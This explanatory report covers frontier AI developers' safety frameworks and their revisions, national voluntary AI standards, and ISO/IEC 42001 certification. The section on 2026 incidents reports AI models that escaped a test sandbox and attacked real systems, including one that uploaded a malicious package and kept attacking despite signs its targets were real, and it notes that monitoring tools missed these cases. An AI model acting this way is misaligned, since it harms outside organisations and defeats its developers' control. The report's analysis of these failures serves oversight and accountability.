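Both assessments found that the frameworks do not define risk thresholds clearly enough. All twelve developers scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they will accept in terms that an outsider could verify. Under the Seoul text, it "should be possible to assess" whether a threshold has been breached, but companies tend to use words like "severe" without saying what would count. This makes it hard to dispute a developer's decision that its model falls just below a threshold. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers likewise complained that the thresholds are rarely numerical.

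### Rewriting the rules

Developers can change thresholds they find inconvenient. xAI published a draft framework with specific thresholds in February 2025, released its Grok 4 model in July, and published a final framework without those thresholds in August. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4's hacking ability exceeded the thresholds in the draft. xAI also weakened a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards, and now says only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of what it publishes.

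Google DeepMind made quieter changes in the third version of its framework. The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research had given a figure, such as doubling the rate of progress from 2020 to 2024, but now refers to "historical rates". Google DeepMind also dropped the names of the three councils that had overseen the framework, and allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at either company. Some may have been sensible corrections, but outsiders cannot tell without published reasons, which the Seoul signatories had promised to give.

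Anthropic made a larger change and gave reasons for it. Its original policy of September 2023 required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The policy set capability levels and the protections each one required, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0, which removed the promise to pause unilaterally. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. METR's *Published company policies* lists four later versions of the policy.

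The person who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post argues that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that Anthropic's staff had never told them the policy held only if other companies adopted one like it, and called making an unconditional promise conditional a "massive" change. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agreed that Anthropic had basically given up hard commitments, but thought it better to break them openly than silently later.

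Anthropic handled its revision more honestly than xAI or Google DeepMind did, and arguably met the Seoul requirement to explain itself. The new policy is harder to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model at all if its risks stay too high, which made no exception for companies whose competitors carry on. Anthropic could reply that the clause on evolving approaches covers this too, but then companies could use that clause to excuse themselves from any of the commitments.

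The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pause pledges, and one said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". When companies tie their safeguards to competitors' behaviour, one company's lower standard becomes a reason for the next to lower its own. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry association, rightly points out that a fixed threshold puts a careful developer at a disadvantage if a less careful one ignores it. A careful company that fell behind would also have less influence over how others build the technology. But these are reasons to bind every developer to the same rule, which no company can do by revising its own framework.

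### Models that entered outside systems in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The models then compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic then reviewed its own records, reported three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and added a fourth in September. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Meta has also disclosed an incident.

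The fullest account is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In all four cases, Anthropic was testing how well its Claude models could hack, using tests built by an outside partner. It told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models gained access to real organisations' systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. In another case, a research model stopped its attack once it recognised that the target was real.

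In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated, but it withdrew that judgement in September. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task.

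Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's separate incident, which involved the same model but had a different cause. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model then took unauthorised actions.

Developers had promised little that would have prevented any of this. Their frameworks deal mainly with what people might do with a dangerous model. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment, the median score for safeguards against models that act against their developers' wishes was 6 per cent. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches", and Anthropic promised to develop an argument for its models' safety but gave no plan for developing it. Nine of the twelve developers scored zero for looking for risks they had not already listed, and the other three scored at most 10 per cent.

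The frameworks also rely on testing to discover danger, but in this case the tests themselves caused the damage. Developers often switch off a model's safeguards against hacking to find out what it can do at full strength. That makes sense in a sealed environment, but if containment fails, the developer has accidentally released the most dangerous version of its model, and a threshold meant to govern public release does not help.

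Anthropic acknowledges in its assessment that its other checks performed poorly. Its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. The fourth incident occurred in January 2026, but the company did not find it until August because its first search of about 141,000 test records had missed some. One of its newer monitoring tools would have overlooked the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the tool to conclude that nothing was real.

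Outsiders know these details because Anthropic chose to publish them, and it gave METR wide access to investigate. METR can read records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff can share confidential information with it. This is more outside scrutiny than Anthropic's framework required for such an event. The first agreement runs for only eight weeks, though Anthropic says it will give METR as long as it needs.

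### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases

OpenAI's framework faced its first serious test in the summer of 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which reported preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might meet the framework's Critical threshold for hacking. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks, which Fortune describes as the first time the company had paused aspects of development over safety.

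OpenAI's partial pause is good evidence that a voluntary rule can hold when obeying it is expensive. In June, according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic had each endorsed pausing on condition that companies in several countries stopped at the same time. Two months later, OpenAI stopped part of its work alone. But it decided for itself whether the threshold applied and how long to wait, and it announced at the same time that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign but argued that a pause should last until the company meets a safety standard, not for a fixed period.

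OpenAI's second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. It came after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes what the company changed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

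The review before staff use fills a gap that both OpenAI and its critics had noticed. In July, the company had reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of one model exposed failures its tests had missed, and that it had suspended access. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had complained that outside testers finished only after OpenAI's staff had been using a model widely for some time.

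The largest change may be the move towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A capability threshold requires a developer to act only once tests show danger, whereas a safety case requires it to show that going ahead is acceptable, so missing evidence counts against the developer. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026 during the second pause, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

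OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Regulators in those industries also examine safety cases and can reject them, while OpenAI has so far set the requirement for itself.

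## National frameworks of 2023 and 2024, from Australia to Japan

The Seoul commitments cover a small number of developers. Most organisations buy their AI from others, and in 2023 and 2024 several governments wrote guidance that covers these buyers too. Australia's is among the most detailed. The National AI Centre published its *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) on 5 September 2024. The government replaced it after 13 months and later marked it as no longer in use, so companies' earlier declarations that they followed it now refer to a retired document.

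### Australia's ten guardrails

The National AI Centre, a government body that helps businesses adopt AI, addressed the standard to all Australian organisations but wrote it mainly for deployers. Most deployers rely on a system that another company built, so most of the guardrails in the centre's *The 10 guardrails* come with advice on what to agree with suppliers and put in contracts.

The right-hand column of this table shows which of the six practices that replaced the guardrails now covers most of each one.

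| Guardrail (2024) | What the organisation does | Practice since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Appoints an overall owner for AI, sets a strategy and trains staff | Decide who is accountable |
| 2. Risk management | Sets its risk tolerance and assesses each system, repeatedly | Measure and manage risks |
| 3. Data and security | Documents where data comes from, and protects data and systems | Test and monitor |
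| 4. Testing | Tests against criteria it has set, then monitors the system in use | Test and monitor |
| 5. Human control | Gives a competent person the authority to intervene | Maintain human control |
| 6. Informing users | Discloses AI decisions, interactions and content | Share essential information |
| 7. Challenges | Lets affected people contest uses and outcomes | Understand impacts and plan accordingly |
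| 8. Supply chain | Exchanges information with developers or deployers | Share essential information |
| 9. Records | Keeps an inventory and documents that third parties can assess | Share essential information |
| 10. Stakeholders | Consults the people affected, with attention to fairness | Understand impacts and plan accordingly |

An organisation had to adopt all ten guardrails to adopt the standard fully, so a claim to follow it was clearer than a claim to align with NIST's framework.

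Guardrail 4 is the most exacting. For each harm it has identified, the organisation sets a measurable criterion that, if met, should keep the harm under control. It records the criteria in a registry, along with why it chose them and why it considers them adequate. It then tests the system, records the result of every test case, and has the person accountable for the system authorise its release. Organisations still set their own limits. Under this guardrail, though, the second lender in the NIST example, which raised its error limit to 2 per cent after seeing its results, would have had to explain in writing why 2 per cent was good enough.

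But nobody outside the organisation has to read that explanation. Guardrail 9 is about keeping records that third parties could use to assess compliance, but the standard had no certificate, so companies normally just declared that they complied. Guardrail 1 has the word "publish" in its title, but none of its detailed actions mentions publishing.

### A warehouse and a shop

The National AI Centre's *Applying and adopting the standard through examples* contains four fictional cases. In the most technical one, a manufacturer called ManufaxCo builds a system that monitors factory floors through cameras and warns staff about spills, obstructions and people in unsafe areas. Workers can also give it spoken commands. Under guardrail 2, the company identifies reliability, fairness to all workers, and privacy as concerns.

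It then sets its criteria under guardrail 4. The system must detect more than 90 per cent of hazards, and fewer than 30 per cent of its work stoppages may be unnecessary. It must raise an alarm if something blocks a camera for more than 20 seconds, and run at least 99.5 per cent of the time over three months. It must also understand at least 90 per cent of spoken commands across different accents and pass a privacy audit.

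These limits are looser than they look. In a factory with 200 hazards a month, the system could miss 19 of them, stop work 77 times when there was no hazard, and still meet the limits. That may be much better than a tired supervisor would do, but the example includes no reasons for choosing these limits, although ManufaxCo would record those reasons under guardrail 4.

In a pilot, the system raises too many false alarms. The developers trace the problem to differences in lighting, camera angles and wall colours between the training data and the pilot plant, and retrain the system. Meanwhile, workers report that the voice control works poorly with some accents, and ManufaxCo switches to another vendor's model. The company had a criterion for accents from the start, but in the example the workers are the ones who notice the failure. After the launch, the plant receives new machinery that was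 not in the training data, and several near misses follow before the developers retrain the system again.

This is a realistic account of how a system that passed its tests can become unsafe because its surroundings change. But all the technical checking is internal. A separate team at ManufaxCo reviews the system before final rollout and recommends better camera positions. Under guardrail 4, a system's developers should not lead its audits, but the auditors may work for the same company.

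In another case, the guardrails lead EcoRetail, a chain of 15 shops, to reject a facial recognition system for catching shoplifters. The vendor claims 99 per cent accuracy, which could mean three wrong identifications a day among 300 visitors. When the staff ask whether the figure is the same for everyone, they learn that accuracy falls to 95 per cent for some racial groups, which means five times as many errors. The vendor also cannot explain where it got its database of faces. This may be the strongest example in favour of the standard, because EcoRetail needed only simple arithmetic and a good question from its staff to reach its decision.

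### The mandatory guardrails proposed in 2024

Alongside the standard, the government published a paper on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. According to the Gradient Institute's *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard*, the paper defines high-risk AI, lists ten guardrails, and gives options for enforcing them. Gradient contributed to both documents, and its chief executive sat on the expert group that the government consulted on the paper.

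The law firm White & Case's *Australia launches new AI guidance* explains that nine of the ten mandatory guardrails were identical to the voluntary ones. The tenth required a conformity assessment to demonstrate and certify compliance, instead of stakeholder consultation. A company could therefore prepare for most of the mandatory guardrails in advance, and the National AI Centre encouraged this by telling organisations that their records might contribute to future assessments "mandated for use in high-risk settings".

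That reason for adopting the standard disappeared on 2 December 2025, when the government released its National AI Plan without the mandatory guardrails. In *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*, legal scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) call this a "major reversal". According to White & Case, the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had taken the view that such rules would discourage innovation. In its March 2026 response to a Senate inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) confirmed that existing laws on privacy, consumer protection, discrimination and other matters would remain the foundation of its approach to AI. It added that its new AI Safety Institute would test advanced models and advise ministers, but would not be a regulator.

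Existing law has some force. The National AI Centre cites the hotel-search company Trivago, which had to pay A$44.7 million after the Federal Court found that it had misled consumers. Its algorithm had ranked offers partly by the fees that booking sites paid. But the court acted only after consumers had overpaid. The mandatory guardrails would have required a company with a high-risk system to show that it had done its checks, even if no one had complained.

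The government has since returned to mandatory rules, but for different companies. In July 2026, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced "Australian Standards for AI" in *AI in Australia's interests*. These mainly concerned the power, water and location of large data centres and, despite their name, had little to do with the voluntary standard. The ministers expected to legislate them in early 2027.

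On 10 November, after an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal, the prime minister widened the plan. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator would enforce standards on every frontier AI company operating in Australia. These companies would have to manage serious risks, secure their models throughout development and use, and report incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the AI Safety Institute would independently assess models and that companies that refused independent checks could face penalties. A parliamentary committee also recommended a regulator later that month, but Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* notes that none of the committee's proposals is law.

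The 2024 proposal would likely have covered employers that use AI to choose whom to interview, but nothing in the November plan, as the government has described it so far, would apply to them.

### What a company that had declared conformity was left with

The government replaced the voluntary standard on 21 October 2025 with the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), which condensed the ten guardrails into six practices, removed redundant language, and added developers to the intended readers. The guidance comes in a short version for beginners and a detailed one for organisations with complex or higher-risk systems. *Governance doesn't stand still* (Bloch, Guyot and Griffith, 2025), from the law firm Allens, reports that most of the industry groups consulted had wanted something shorter and more practical, especially for small businesses.

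By August 2026 the National AI Centre had marked the old standard as "no longer in use" and replaced by the Essential AI Practices, which are the same six practices under a newer name.

An insurer that had declared in early 2025 that it met all ten guardrails would not have lost a certificate when the six practices replaced them, because none existed, and its inventory and test reports would have been as useful as before. White & Case advised such companies that they could keep using their existing policies and revise them in time. Bloch and colleagues suggested comparing those policies with the six practices to find any gaps. The government also published a crosswalk from the old text to the new, which is still an appendix in the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2026).

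But the insurer can't just change the name in its declaration, because the recommendations differ. The current detailed version, the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption*, says organisations should report serious incidents to regulators or the public within a reasonable time, whereas guardrail 8 was about telling suppliers. The new guidance also says they should weigh the consequences of not using an AI system, while the old standard warned them not to let the benefits of AI distract them from its harms.

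Customers would also learn less from a new declaration than from the old one. Under the current guidance, organisations can start with what matters most to them and "don't need to do everything at once". This is sensible for a small business, but it means a company can say it follows the six practices when it has only begun.

The National AI Centre told businesses that if they complied with the standard, "they will also comply with international laws". No voluntary document could guarantee that, and the European Commission's researchers found that even ISO/IEC 42001 fell short of the AI Act's requirements. If the insurer ever made the same claim, it should correct it.

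### Canada, Japan, Singapore and China

**Canada** published its voluntary code on 27 September 2023 for companies that develop advanced generative AI or manage its operation. Cohere and BlackBerry were among the first to sign it. In the code's most specific commitment, developers of systems for public use promise third-party audits before release, but they do not have to publish the results, and the government set up no process for checking compliance. Canada meant the code to apply until its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act became law, but the bill lapsed in January 2025, so Canadian signatories, like Australian companies, had prepared for a law that was never passed. In March 2025, the government added a guide for managers of AI systems but did not change the commitments.

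**Japan**'s AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries issued on 19 April 2024, merged several older sets of guidelines. They contain separate advice for developers, for providers who build AI into products or services, and for business users, all based on ten shared principles. Each company chooses most of its own measures and should match its effort to the risk. The guidelines are most specific about the most advanced systems, whose developers should follow the G7's Hiroshima code. Companies can check themselves with the checklists and worksheets in the appendices, but nobody collects the answers. The ministries intended to keep revising the text, and released version 1.1 in March 2025.

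**Singapore** finalised its Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI on 30 May 2024. It covers nine areas, from data to incident reporting, and is meant for policymakers as well as companies. Its most concrete idea is a "food label" for models, on which developers would disclose details such as the data used, test results, known risks and intended uses.

Unlike the other four countries, Singapore also offers software for checking. AI Verify, which dates from 2022, combines a questionnaire about a company's processes with technical tests of fairness, robustness and explainability. The company runs the tests on its own computers and gets a report it can show to others. The original tests suited conventional models, such as those that score loan applications, so in 2024 Singapore added Project Moonshot for testing large language models. Neither tool sets a pass mark for ethics, and a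 company can keep a bad report from its own tests to itself. In January 2026 Singapore published a companion framework for AI agents.

**China**'s national cybersecurity standards committee issued its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. The framework pairs a list of risks with technical countermeasures, and gives separate guidelines to developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public. Under its guidelines, users in key sectors, such as government departments and operators of critical infrastructure, should not rely wholly on AI for decisions and should be able to switch quickly to people or conventional methods after an accident. The framework has no certificate or audit of its own. China also has binding rules for generative AI, so companies there cannot treat the framework as a substitute for law. The committee issued version 2.0 in September 2025,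 with more on open-source models and loss of human control.

| Demand | Australia | Canada | Japan | Singapore | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named responsibility | An accountable person for each system | Staff who know their duties | A person responsible for accountability | Duties that follow each party's control over the system | Separate duties for each role |
| Risk assessment | For each system, repeatedly | Foreseeable harm, including misuse | In proportion to the risk | Mainly through safety evaluations | A catalogue of risks and countermeasures |
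| Testing | Against criteria the organisation has justified | Varied methods, including simulated attacks | Most detailed for advanced systems | Common tests and independent testers | Regular safety tests |
| Disclosure | When AI decides, interacts or creates content | Systems that people could mistake for humans | That AI is in use, and its limits | A "food label" for models | Abilities, limits and intended users |
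| Human oversight | A trained person who can intervene | Monitoring for harmful use after release | Human judgement where appropriate | No separate heading | No complete reliance on AI in key sectors |
| Records | An inventory that third parties can assess | A database of reported incidents | Documents that support later explanations | Incident reports | Test reports |

Singapore's gap under human oversight is smaller than it seems, because its general AI framework of 2020 already covered how far people should be involved in decisions. All five governments therefore want much the same six things. They differ more in how a company would prove it has done them. Canada's developers promise an outside audit, Singapore's companies can produce a test report, and Japan's companies can fill in a worksheet.

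### Reusing evidence from one country in another

This overlap is why companies like crosswalks. Suppose the Australian insurer uses AI to sort claims and opens a branch in Singapore. Its inventory already lists who is accountable for the system, what data went into it, how it performed in tests and when somebody last reviewed it. Singapore has published crosswalks from AI Verify to NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. If the insurer has organised its records by either, it can find the matching row and attach the policy it already has instead of writing a new one.

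A crosswalk works better in one direction than the other. A full Australian test report would probably satisfy a general Japanese principle about safety, but a ticked Japanese checklist would not satisfy Australia's guardrail 4, because it contains no test results. A row can also match requirements that differ, as with suppliers in NIST's crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001. A row labelled "audit" would match Canada's audits with Australia's, although Canada's developers promised to bring in a third party and ManufaxCo could use its own staff.

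More seriously, a crosswalk matches requirements, but the evidence for meeting them applies to a particular system in a particular place. The insurer's tests may show that the system reads Australian claims accurately, and the table may correctly match Australia's testing requirement with Singapore's. The insurer would still have to test separately whether the system can read a claim from a customer in Singapore that mixes English with Malay or Mandarin.

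Crosswalks also go out of date when the documents they connect do. A company that matched its policies to the ten guardrails in 2024 would now be referring its customers to a standard that the Australian government has told everyone to stop using.

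## Certification and what it tells customers

Companies that followed the national frameworks could mostly give customers only their own assurance that they had done so, while a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can also offer an outside auditor's conclusion. How much a customer learns from the certificate depends on its scope and who issued it, and the customer usually has to ask about both.

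### How an audit runs

Certifiers work under two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to any body that certifies management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for AI. *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces most of the two standards' clauses.

The company first proposes a scope. The certifier has to make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the statement of applicability reflects this. If a system in the scope depends on an outsourced service or shared computers, the company's risk assessment has to cover those too. But the company does not have to include every product it sells.

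The company also tells the certifier who, if anyone, advised it on its management system, and whether it wants to withhold anything from the auditors, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier concludes that it cannot audit adequately without that material, the audit cannot go ahead until the company grants access.

Stage 1 is mostly a review of the AI policy, the risk assessment and the other required documents. The auditors check whether the company is ready and warn it of anything that could later count as a failure. In stage 2, they interview staff, watch people work and examine records to find out whether the company does what its documents describe. This typically takes one to three weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Because the auditors can look at only a sample, they have to tell the company, both at the closing meeting and in the written report, that some uncertainty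 remains.

The auditors class each failure to meet a requirement as major or minor. A major failure affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. A missing signature on one training record would probably be minor, but never having assessed the impact of any of the company's systems would be major. The certifier must verify that the company has corrected a major failure before it issues a certificate, and if it cannot verify this within six months, it must repeat stage 2. For a minor failure, the certifier needs only to accept the company's plan for fixing it, so a newly certified company can still have several known failings.

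Auditors are not allowed to suggest what caused a failure or how to fix it, because they would then be judging their own advice on the next visit. Other people at the certifier decide on certification.

The certificate lasts three years. The auditors return for a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year, with the first inside 12 months of the certification decision. NABCB notes that this audit need not cover the whole management system, but it always includes complaints, recent changes, earlier failures and how the company advertises its certificate. The company has a fuller audit before renewal. Between visits, the company must report major changes to its management system without delay, and the certifier may come at short notice to investigate a complaint. The certifier must suspend the certificate if the company persistently fails to meet the requirements or refuses the regular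 audits.

Yearly visits are infrequent for AI because a developer could release several models between them. For most of that time, customers rely on the developer to follow its own rules for testing changes.

### Who checks the certifiers

Accreditation bodies check certifiers, partly by watching some of their audits, and certificates issued under one country's accreditation generally count in others. When DQS (2026), a German certifier, gained accreditation from the US body ANAB in February 2026, it told customers that the mutual recognition scheme of the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) would cover its certificates. The forum had ceased operations on 1 January 2026, according to a notice on an archived page of the IAF (2024), which directs readers to a new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation. The old name alone is no reason for a buyer to suspect that a certificate is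 fake.

ANAB was the first of these bodies known to have accredited a certifier for ISO/IEC 42001. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) dates ANAB's accreditation of the American firm Schellman to 24 September 2024 and the Dutch accreditation of the British Standards Institution (BSI) to that December. Tesseract is a consultancy that sells checks on suppliers' AI claims, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, but it bases its timeline on published announcements.

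BSI announced the first UK accreditation for the standard on 17 November 2025 (BSI, 2025), though it is usually dated to January 2026, when BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) appeared. It was the first from the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), although BMTA wrongly calls it the world's first.

More certifiers have followed. In September 2025, UKAS had seven certifiers close to accreditation and 12 more applying, and was observing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. BSI added American accreditation in March 2026 (BSI, 2026). The joint body for Australia and New Zealand had accredited four certifiers by September 2026, according to *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026).

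#### What ISO/IEC 42006 added

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025. ISO (2025) explains that auditors need specialised knowledge to judge how a company handles data quality, ethics and transparency in AI. The general rules already required auditors to be competent, but certifiers had to work out for themselves what competence in AI meant.

Each auditor now needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems. They also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience auditing management systems. The team as a whole must know all the controls in Annex A and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. Certifiers may not outsource audits.

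The new standard also widens the ban on consulting. A certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name.

A year of AI-related work is not much experience, and the rules for team leaders are even looser until the end of 2027. Until then, they can substitute three information-security audits for the three ISO/IEC 42001 audits that the standard otherwise requires. This was probably unavoidable, because almost nobody had led an AI audit in 2025, but it means that some teams are still learning how to do AI audits while auditing clients.

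Companies could buy certificates for about 19 months before these rules existed. During that time, some certifiers had no accreditation for the standard, and accreditors assessed others against the general rules. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) explains that Canada's accreditor approved its first certifier using the draft of ISO/IEC 42006, and began moving that certifier to the final text once it came out.

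An early certificate may still rest on a thorough audit, but the buyer has less reason to assume so, and some of these certificates will remain valid until mid-2028. Buyers can check whether the certifier has since gained accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 and applied the new rules at its latest surveillance audit. If it has, the date on the original certificate matters much less.

### Who has a certificate

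Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced its certificate in November 2024, calling itself the first major cloud provider to announce one. Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* lists the four services the certificate covers: Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models; Q Business, an assistant for office work; Textract, which reads documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. AWS completed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings.

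Most of the other dates below come from *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement* (2026) by Bright Defense, a company that helps others prepare for certification. The entry for KPMG comes from Insurance-Canada.ca's *KPMG International becomes first Big Four international entity to attain ISO 42001* (2025). The entry for Aventra, a Malaysian technology company, comes from a press release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Among the Giants* (2026).

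| Date | Company | What the company announced |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | AWS | A certificate for four named services |
| 13 January 2025 | Anthropic | Independent validation of its AI management system |
| 12 June 2025 | Snowflake | A certificate |
| 18 December 2025 | ServiceNow | A certificate for its AI, including agents and tools that use other companies' models |
| 31 December 2025 | KPMG International | A certificate for its global AI management |
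| 27 January 2026 | Boston Consulting Group (BCG) | A place "among the first 100" certified organisations |
| 6 October 2026 | Aventra | A certificate for its operations, infrastructure and core applications |

OpenAI says its certificate covers its consumer and business products and models, a much broader scope than the four services AWS's certificate originally covered. A reader who knew only that both companies were certified would not know that the scope differed.

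#### How many there are

In September 2026, Bright Defense found no verified figure for worldwide adoption of ISO/IEC 42001, and NovelVista, a training company, reports that ISO keeps no consolidated count. ISO surveys certificates every year, but ISO/IEC 42001 was not among the 16 standards in the 2024 survey, according to GlobalSTD's summary (2025). The next edition counts accredited certificates that were valid on 31 December 2025, so it excludes any issued in 2026 (Global ACI, *ISO Survey 2025*, 2026).

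The remaining counts of certified organisations come from companies with something to sell. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, put the total at fewer than 500 in early 2026. NovelVista cites industry estimates of about 350 by the middle of the year, and Aventra claimed in October that there were fewer than 400. BCG's claim shows how early it was certified, but not how many other organisations had certificates by the time it announced this.

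These figures are compatible, partly because "fewer than" gives only an upper limit. They suggest a few hundred certified organisations. Each of these companies benefits if the certificate looks rare, and none of the figures shows how many certificates are accredited.

### How buyers use certificates

A large buyer usually begins with a questionnaire about who is responsible for the supplier's AI, what data goes into it and how the supplier tests it. A supplier with 300 customers may have to answer 300 slightly different versions. A supplier with a certificate can answer some of the questions by attaching it, and Bright Defense warns that suppliers without one may face longer questionnaires and slower sales. Bright Defense profits from that worry, but it concedes that nobody knows how soon buyers will routinely require the certificate rather than just consider it an advantage.

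A supplier's answers about its certification go out of date, so a careful buyer puts the important ones in the contract. A clause might oblige the supplier to keep an accredited certificate for a named product and to report any suspension or reduction in scope within five working days. Without such a clause, the buyer might never learn of the change, because the general rules require a certifier to disclose a certificate's status to anyone who asks, but not to warn the supplier's customers.

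Microsoft began accepting certificates from suppliers in place of outside assessments in stages. *An Overview of Microsoft DPR, Its New AI Requirements* (Schellman, Cloud Security Alliance, 2024) describes how Microsoft added AI to version 10 of its data protection requirements. In the next version, according to the compliance company Drata, Microsoft accepted ISO/IEC 42001 certification as an alternative to an assessment for "Sensitive Use" AI. The current guide, from March 2026, extends this option to all suppliers of AI systems, whose certificate "can be offered to validate compliance against Section K", the AI section.

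Microsoft reserves the right to order an assessment of even a certified supplier, for example to confirm that the supplier has fixed the cause of a data incident.

Microsoft is more careful about the scope of security certificates than of AI certificates. It tells suppliers of online software, "Please do not submit a datacenter certification", because it wants a security certificate that covers the service it is buying. Its supplier guide has no similar instruction for ISO/IEC 42001 and does not require the certifier to be accredited. Microsoft's reviewers may well check both scope and accreditation, but a smaller buyer that copied these terms should add requirements for both.

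A buyer that prefers NIST's framework has to question suppliers because there is no certificate for it. Some suppliers may offer NIST's crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 to connect the two. Tesseract Academy found that none of the crosswalk's 281 references points directly to a control in Annex A. They point to the main clauses or to the advice in Annex B, whose numbering corresponds to Annex A, so a reader can usually work out which control is relevant.

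### A vendor with ten products and two on its certificate

Suppose a vendor sells ten AI products to universities. Its certificate covers two of them, a chatbot that answers questions about the library and a program that captions lectures. A university wants to buy one of the other eight, which marks essays and flags possible plagiarism. On its home page, the vendor describes itself as "ISO/IEC 42001 certified".

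That line is true, but the certificate leaves out the essay marker, the product that could do a student the most harm. The vendor may have had a good reason to start small, as AWS did with its four services. Even so, certifiers must forbid clients to imply that a certificate covers activities outside its scope, or that it certifies a product at all. The line is just about acceptable on the home page but would be misleading on the page that sells the essay marker.

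The university could ask for the following.

| Request | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|
| The certificate, with its number, dates and full scope | Whether the scope includes the essay marker |
| The certifier, its accreditor and the date of its accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether anyone had checked the certifier's competence in AI audits when it issued the certificate |
| The statement of applicability, in the version named on the certificate | Which controls the vendor left out, and why |
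| The date and findings of the latest audit | Known failings and what the vendor is doing about them |
| Confirmation of the certificate's status from the certifier | Whether it has suspended or withdrawn the certificate |
| The impact assessment for the essay marker | Whether the vendor applies its certified process to its other products |
| Test results for the essay marker | How often it is wrong, and about whom |

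Tesseract Academy recommends the first three requests and suggests making them together. It points out that a certifier's accreditation for information security or quality does not carry over to AI. The remaining requests are more intrusive, and the university may need bargaining power to get answers.

Suppose the vendor replies that its certificate dates from March 2025 and that its certifier gained accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in February 2026. The certifier was therefore not yet accredited for this work when it issued the certificate. The March 2026 surveillance audit took place after accreditation, so the university should give that audit more weight than the original one.

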